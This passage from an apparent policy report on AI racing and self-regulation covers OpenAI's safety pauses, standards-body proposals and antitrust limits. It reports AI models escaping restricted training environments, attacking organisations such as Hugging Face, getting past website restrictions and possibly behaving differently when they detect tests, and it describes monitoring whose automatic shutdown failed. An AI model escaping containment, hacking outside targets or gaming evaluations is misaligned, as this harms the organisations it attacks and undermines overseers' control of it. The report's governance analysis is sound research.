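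It is less clear whether the threshold caused the two-week pause. Fortune (2026) points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. But if the two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the pause must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its systems more secure. Early test results for Astra may have contributed, but the company probably would have paused some training without them.

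Public pressure probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were demanding an explanation from OpenAI. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the incident and Astra together as the developments that had "added urgency" to the company's work. Managers whose own models have just attacked another company also have reasons to stop that are unrelated to publicity.

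OpenAI reported that the restrictions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. This makes Astra better evidence of restraint than a promise that was easy to keep. The delay was short, however. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

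Outsiders had no fixed standard for checking that judgment. In a test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, and OpenAI had further filters behind the refusals. The framework does not specify whether 91.5% is enough. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it may partly reflect Astra recognising the test, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

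OpenAI approved Astra under the existing version of its framework, so its plan to change the framework does not seem to have been a way to get the model released.

### The second escape

On 20 September another research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

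In August OpenAI had told its staff to pause a run if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this was such an alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours. That would be the clearest case of OpenAI breaking its own safety rule, though the rule was an operating procedure, not a capability threshold.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of its most capable models with tools. It abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one with better alignment. It did not cite a capability threshold as the reason. OpenAI says the pause began on the day of the escape, about a week before the company announced it, so publicity about this escape can't have caused the pause. But OpenAI was already facing a Senate investigation over Hugging Face and had good reason to avoid another accident.

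On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed the training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. On 18 November it described the new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now takes place offline. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the run stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. The company also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

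These rules come close to an AI equivalent of the Basel floor because they apply to frontier training in general, but OpenAI can weaken them itself, which a bank cannot do with the Basel floor.

Anthropic's safeguards also failed during testing, when its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. Meta's models also reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In August Anthropic nevertheless said it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and cited its 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The escape weakens that argument but doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy, which promises a delay only for models that could automate AI research.

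Developers have therefore accepted delays of several weeks, mostly after something had already gone wrong. Astra is the best evidence that a test result can be enough to cause a delay, but OpenAI obtained that result less than three weeks after learning that its models had attacked another company. It might have been less cautious if the attack had not happened.

### How much can outsiders find out?

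Few companies in any industry describe their accidents in as much detail as OpenAI described these events. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate its models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

Even so, outsiders depended heavily on when OpenAI disclosed incidents. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. In June, an agent had got past restrictions on a health statistics website, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen individual patients' records. In September, Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when TechSpot reported it, and the department found no sign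 that the attempt had succeeded.

Organisations that are attacked may find traces of the attack. Outsiders are much less likely to learn that a company ran a weak test or interpreted a threshold leniently, unless an employee tells them, because this usually leaves no evidence outside the company.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that one of these, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and repeatedly violated its policies. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He also says that "talking to METR was my job".

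Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific reasons. It may have had good grounds, since a company has to protect secrets that could help someone steal or misuse its models. But the three former employees say their colleagues are now afraid to speak up, and those colleagues are the most likely to notice when someone has made a test too easy.

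## Does competition on capability remove the reasons to comply?

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra for less than a month. A company that waits much longer may lose customers to a rival, so its gain from exceeding its own threshold depends on what its rivals do. The inequality q × L > G omits this dependence because the gain, G, is fixed.

### Two companies at their thresholds

In an invented example, two companies each have a model that has reached the company's own threshold, and neither has its safeguards ready. Each can wait or release the model anyway. The table shows what one of them earns, in millions of dollars. The last row applies if that company belongs to a standards body and expects to lose $30 million by exceeding its threshold, for instance because the body has a 60% chance of exposing it and exposure would cost it $50 million.

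| | Rival keeps to its threshold | Rival exceeds its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps to its threshold | 60 | 0 |
| Company exceeds it, no penalty | 80 | 40 |
| Company exceeds it, expected penalty of 30 | 50 | 10 |

Without a penalty, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by exceeding its threshold, whatever the other does. It earns 80 instead of 60 if its rival waits, and 40 instead of 0 if its rival goes ahead. Both therefore go ahead and earn 40, although each would have earned 60 if both had waited.

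The penalty makes restraint stable between two members. If one waits, the other earns 60 by waiting too and only 50 by going ahead. But a member that expects the other to go ahead earns 10 by going ahead too and 0 by waiting, so two members that distrust each other can still race.

If the rival is outside the body, it faces no penalty and goes ahead. The member then gets 0 if it waits and 10, after the penalty, if it goes ahead, so it goes ahead too. Before the penalty, the member gains 20 by exceeding its threshold when its rival waits and 40 when its rival goes ahead, so only a penalty of more than 40 would deter it here. A member that faced such a penalty could leave the body. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because it expected rivals to continue if it paused.

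### What do models of the race find?

The invented figures leave out any disaster that would hurt the companies themselves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman included one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. Suppose one team has skill 0.6 and chooses care 0.5, for a score of 0.1. A team with skill 0.5 that chooses care 0.3 scores 0.2 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In the model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

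In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the race as a collective action problem and identify five things that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to figures in the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual restraint (the 60), lose less by waiting alone (the 0), gain less by going ahead alone (the 80) or suffer more when everyone goes ahead (the 40). The fifth is confidence that the others will cooperate.

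A disaster that would ruin every company makes going ahead less attractive, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when this is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of losing all their future profits. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

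(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the extra profit growth from racing outweighs the danger, and the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above 1, they can sustain one, and an all-out race is no longer stable, because a firm with a small lead would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other. A standards body would be most useful in this range, because it could give each firm a reason to expect restraint.

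The firms in this model agree on how dangerous the race is, but real developers disagree. A developer that considers the risk small will act as if the risk were below the lower cutoff. The model also has no third firm that could ignore the other two.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide a new model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, firms can't sustain the safe pace if the delay is too long, at least when the risk can't rise above the upper cutoff. To see why, suppose the invented companies face the same choice every year, without any penalty, and there is always a 60% chance that the race will last another year. Each waits until it discovers that the other has gone ahead, and from then on it goes ahead too.

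- If both always wait, each can expect to earn 150 in total.
- If one goes ahead and its rival finds out after a year, it can expect 140.
- If its rival finds out after two years, it can expect 164.

A standards body that exposed breaches within a year could therefore sustain restraint here without punishing anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information increases the danger, but its teams choose only once, so they can't respond to a breach. They can only take less care when they learn that the race is close. A body may do better to report whether its members keep to their thresholds than how far ahead each one is.

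### Would safety audits slow the race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. Each divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Slowing down usually reduces the risk, but a lab accepts another month of delay only if the reduction is large enough. The reduction it requires is

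N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs (3), r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits (0.25%), κ is how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). The total is about 8.3% a month. A rule that slowed all three labs equally would not change their odds of winning, so together they would accept a delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

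In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

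In the model, labs partly cancel out a safety requirement by racing harder. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%, but adding a common limit on capability research would cut it to about 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects its audits may reduce the risk but won't slow the race.

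### Do people race in practice?

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game by Domingos and Han between two companies. In each round, each company chooses either safe development, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and a company can cover the distance of nine safe rounds in six unsafe ones. Each unsafe choice makes a company more likely to lose everything at the end.

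In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Company directors have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and more advisers, but the result suggests that a standards body should worry most about the companies trying to catch up.

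Voluntary pledges can work in such models if somebody punishes those who break them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022), companies choose whether to sign a pledge, and either the other companies or a government punishes signatories that break it. This produced good results in all the short races modelled, whereas punishing every risky choice sometimes did more harm than good. But these pledges were binding once signed, and a company can escape a self-declared threshold more easily, by rewriting it.

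Evidence from the actual industry is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

### Which lessons from older industries carry over?

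In their study of voluntary safety programmes, Simpson and colleagues draw lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. They argue that such programmes can play an important part in governing AI because they use the developers' own expertise and resources. This argument is more convincing where a problem needs expertise than where a company has to give up a profitable release. The practices that helped aviation and nuclear power also differ in how much members must give up to follow them.

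Of the safety practices used in other industries, sharing reports of accidents and near misses should transfer best to AI. A developer would lose little by describing a trick that gets past its filters, just as an airline loses little by telling others about a dangerous approach to a runway. Test results are more sensitive because they show rivals how capable the next model will be.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's method of agreeing on the most effective safety measures could also work for AI safeguards that don't delay a release. But its members used a long record of crashes to work out which measures would have saved lives. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so developers would have to rely much more on judgment.

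Peer review is harder to copy. INPO borrowed inspectors from utilities that mostly did not compete with the plant they inspected. A Google engineer who inspected an unreleased OpenAI model would learn what OpenAI most wants to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*), but only models that were already public. Independent evaluators would avoid most of this problem, though they would still need access that developers may be reluctant to give.

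The utilities' insurer also charged plants more when INPO gave them poor grades. An AI insurer could likewise charge poorly graded developers more to cover ordinary losses, such as a customer's claim for damage, but it would have no record of losses from which to price a catastrophe.

The table compares the sectors on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Sector | Do safety and profit point the same way? | Does one firm's accident harm all? | Can anyone measure the hazard? | Who sets the threshold? | How many firms stand outside? | Does a regulator stand behind the body? |
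|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Mostly | Yes | Fairly well, using near misses | Governments, guided by ICAO | Many airlines skip IATA's audit | Yes, at home and abroad |
| American nuclear power | Mostly, because shutdowns are costly | Yes, severely | Reliability well, meltdown risk poorly | The NRC, with stricter goals from INPO | No utilities, but several startups | Yes |
| Chemicals | For explosions, but not for lawful emissions | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Emissions fairly well | Each company, for its pollution targets | About nine in ten, mostly small | Yes, but many emissions were lawful |
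| Offshore oil | Not when safety checks delay a well | Yes, through stricter rules for everyone | Poorly, because blowouts are rare | The trade association, whose standards regulators copied | None since the rules became compulsory | Yes, but it had too few engineers |
| Banking | Not when less capital means higher returns | Often | Eventually, from loan defaults | Governments, but banks estimated their own risk | None where governments adopt the rules | Yes |
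| Frontier AI | Not when safeguards delay a release | Partly | Poorly, through substitute tests | Each developer | Meta, xAI and Chinese developers, if only the three planners join | Partly, through laws such as California's |

AI development most resembles banking, where competing firms also measured their own risk. But governments set the banks' capital requirement, whereas AI developers set their own safety thresholds and also measure their own risk against them.

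*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and changes faster, and that people disagree more about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. INPO's borrowed inspectors are an example.

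### Is AI less different than it seems?

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the members of a small group can reach an agreement and watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies can. Gan's model supports this to some extent. In the model, two racing labs use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs use 50% and face a 75% chance, and four use 95% and face an 81% chance. But the advantage lasts only while no outsider is close behind. A long pause by the leaders would give outsiders time to catch up, and their competition could then break the agreement.

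Customers may also reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which businesses build products on a developer's AI and bear some of the losses when it fails. These businesses will pay more for a safer AI, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally increases that investment. A bank, for instance, may well pay extra for an AI that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for filters against biological weapons, so demand for reliability probably won't support the safeguards most relevant to catastrophic-harm thresholds.

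Companies that all fear strict regulation have a reason to hold one another to standards, as the utilities did after Three Mile Island. AI developers don't all fear it equally. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei asked in June 2026 for mandatory testing for several severe risks. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. A company that wants regulation won't comply out of fear of it, although it may have other reasons to be careful. The threat of regulation still gives companies that would rather avoid new laws a reason to comply.

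### The calls for a joint slowdown

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

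1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

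OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing its AI development, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh add that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning could let them coordinate without any of them slowing down alone, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026).

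These statements are weaker evidence of restraint than they may seem. In the invented example, each company earns more when its rival waits, whatever it does itself, so even a company that intends to go ahead has a reason to call for restraint. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking developers to pause for six months, and no developer did. But talk can help if each company would hold back once it expected the others to. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is more than talk, because the evaluators could expose a broken promise.

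In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race rewards recklessness but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. A company in second place may see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader settles into a safe pace only after letting its rival catch up, so a lasting agreement might require the leading company to give up its lead.

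### Would an agreement to hold back be legal?

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

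Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that sympathy. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring cases even if the federal government does not.

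The risk depends on the form of the pause. In an earlier paper, Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which, after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, developers stop work on similar models.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because they agree to limit output |
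| Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails | Lower than for a joint contract, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| The law requires the pause | None |

A developer that keeps to its own threshold is pausing alone, so antitrust law gives it no excuse for a breach. But a lone pause is also the least stable kind. Felstead observes that commitments, verification and penalties make a joint pause effective, but also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had an agreement. In the invented example, these measures reduce the gain from going ahead alone from 80 to 50.

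A standards body has more freedom when it writes technical standards, because under an American statute courts weigh the benefits and harms of such work instead of condemning it automatically. For the companies planning a body, agreeing on how to test for a dangerous capability would therefore probably carry much less legal risk than agreeing on when all of them must stop.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Before Amodei's essay appeared, senators had at one point secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill,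 according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted government guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Several suggested that companies describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Officials could then examine a specific agreement and its limits instead of exempting a whole class of agreements in advance. But a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Neither an answer nor an exemption would restrain a rival that stayed outside the agreement.

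## What could the existing and planned AI standards bodies do?

Writing technical standards carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to stop work on a model, and several organisations already write them for AI. Governments also run institutes that test models. None of these bodies sets a capability level above which a developer must withhold a model, so they could usually check a developer only against its own thresholds.

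### Certifying how a company manages risk

ISO and the IEC published the main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. A company that adopts it must write a policy on AI, assess the risks of its systems, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

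ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems and doesn't define any dangerous capability or limit how much risk a company may take. The certification that Responsible Care introduced in 2005 also covered management systems, and it had no discernible effect on chemical companies' emissions.

An auditor could still catch some failures. The invented developer promised not to release a model scoring 60% or more on laboratory questions until outside testers had failed to get around its filters. If a model scored 71% and the developer released it without that outside test, the auditor could record that the developer had ignored its own procedure. But if the developer had tested the model badly and got 48%, the auditor would find only a completed test with the proper signatures. If the developer had changed the rule two weeks before the launch, the auditor could check little more than whether the right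 manager had approved the change.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks. According to the *AI Governance Handbook*, two more followed in 2025: ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit and certify companies.

In their Oxford study, Ziosi and colleagues found that international risk standards are more systematic than developers' own frameworks but often abstract. A developer could use the standards' methods to explain why its framework sets the threshold for a specific danger at 60% rather than 80%.

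James Gealy, a lead author of the study, is now editing a draft standard that is more relevant to the thresholds. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes the draft, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as covering benchmarks and red teaming for language models. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Gealy also edits a preliminary project on the safety of AI models and systems.

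A common test method could reduce under-measurement by fixing, for example, how many attempts a model gets at each question and which tools it may use. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, and a method designed for a model that answers questions one at a time would have missed the groups of cooperating agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum works faster than bodies that need agreement among dozens of national standards institutes. It has workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security, and on safety frameworks. It is now consulting on a framework for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The public can comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will review the responses in consultation with its members.

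Shared methods of this kind could make companies' filters easier to compare. However, the Forum doesn't set capability thresholds or check whether members keep to their own, and it can't object if a member rewrites its framework.

### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models themselves, so they don't have to accept a developer's test results. Of the existing bodies, they are therefore the best remedy for under-measurement.

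The British institute has published findings that a developer might have preferred to keep quiet. It received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of forbidden request, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). It was also the only organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Within a week the institute warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

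The institute can't require either company to hand over a model or act on its findings. It doesn't rule on whether a model has exceeded the developer's own threshold. A universal jailbreak is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were weak, but OpenAI decides whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The American government has had more influence, though not through a formal standard. Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April, and Gadinis writes that it widened access in July only after the federal government approved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this and a later episode involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as improvised regulation. Anthropic had restricted the model before the government intervened, so the case shows only that officials could prolong caution a developer had already chosen.

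CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The Trump administration replaced its first choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Excluding people who have worked for developers protects an institute's independence but also rules out many of the people who know how to test AI models.

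Governments have linked their institutes in an international network. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*). The new name fits its work fairly well, because its members measure what models can do and leave decisions about release to others.

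### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

In June 2026 OpenAI wanted the government to do more of this work, through a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would adopt parts of recent state laws and then override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the company's blueprint for these changes.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee it, and its model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. AI companies would provide most of the money. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

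The body would work as follows:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a score on each. A model that reaches the scores is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a Frontier Lab.
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get past safeguards. At first it writes the tests with the developers' help. Later it writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
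4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

The first step sets a capability threshold only to decide which models to test. The fourth would create a release threshold that developers don't control. Until then, a developer could submit a model for testing and release it even if it fails. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could comply by sharing a model two days before launch.

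Hassabis expects companies to want the Frontier Lab label because it would carry prestige. He may be right while testing is voluntary. But once failing a test can block a release, a developer has a reason to score just below the benchmarks so that it can avoid the test.

Testing before release would also miss models that a company never intends to release, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

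Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it had merit. Kahn suggests that it suited an administration that didn't want to license AI models or pay for testing them.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (also published in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, would have overseen the new body.

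That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to unnamed sources in The Information's article of 24 September, which 李 summarises in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

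Very little of the present plan comes from the companies' own statements. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times. The rest comes from The Information's sources:

- The body, which would have no government oversight, is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.
- It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors, and specify how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made.
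- The three companies have not decided whether it would test models itself. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to do all the testing.
- Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, though the Authority's standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough.

In late September this was still a plan, with no settled membership rules or announced penalties. The working group was discussing candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. It had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

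Scientific advisers without conflicts of interest will be hard to find. Two possible advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, are highly qualified to help write an evaluation standard. But Barnes runs METR, which evaluates models for the companies behind the plan, so she could be advising a body that decides whether METR and its competitors qualify as auditors. Christiano, who advises CAISI, also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he could be helping to write rules for OpenAI.

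### What FINRA has that a voluntary body would lack

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and is funded by them. It writes rules, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules, but most of its power comes from federal law.

Congress first authorised self-regulatory associations of brokers in 1938. Firms were free to stay out, but Congress gave them a strong reason to join by letting an association forbid its members to offer non-members the discounts that brokers gave one another. Non-members therefore had to trade on the same terms as the public. From 1964 the SEC regulated the remaining non-members directly. In 1983 Congress ended that arrangement and required almost every firm that deals with the public to join an association.

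This history is more encouraging for a voluntary AI body than FINRA's present powers, because it shows that competitors may join if membership brings enough business. But AI developers have no comparable discounts to withhold from one another. A cloud provider or a large customer could demand membership. However, Google, a planned member, is a major cloud provider, and a refusal to serve outsiders would invite an antitrust case.

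The table compares FINRA with a body that rests only on an agreement between AI companies.

| | FINRA | A purely voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it | A company can decline to join, or resign |
| Fines | A firm must pay or lose its right to operate | Possible by contract, but a company can leave to avoid future ones |
| Expulsion | The firm can no longer deal with the public | The company loses a badge and keeps selling its models |
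| Individuals | FINRA can bar a broker from the industry | The body can't stop a company from employing anyone |
| Changes to the rules | The SEC must approve most of them | The members or their board decide |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Antitrust | SEC supervision gives its rules considerable protection | Ordinary antitrust law applies |

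The row on rule changes is especially relevant to rewriting. If brokers want to relax a rule, FINRA has to publish the proposal, and the SEC takes public comments before deciding. A voluntary AI body could relax a rule on the day of a launch unless its members had agreed to a waiting period.

The last row matters for Hassabis's most ambitious suggestion, that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough. The body might be able to do this legally if it had federal supervision and a suitable law behind it. If a private association of competitors made the same decision, it would look much more like an agreement to limit output.

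Legal powers haven't made FINRA strict. Kahn quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who says that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Suppose a firm saves $5 million a year by employing too few compliance staff, and FINRA fines it $8 million every third year. Over three years, the firm still saves $7 million after paying the fine.

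FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which works for people who sue brokers, used public records to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Its count may be high because of who its clients are, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If a self-regulator with compulsory membership and a federal supervisor hesitates to offend the firms that fund it, a body whose members can leave will probably hesitate more.

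FINRA's power to close a firm also has limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. Judges are uneasy about a private organisation putting a company out of business without a government check. An AI body with power over releases would probably face the same objection.

### The arguments over self-regulation

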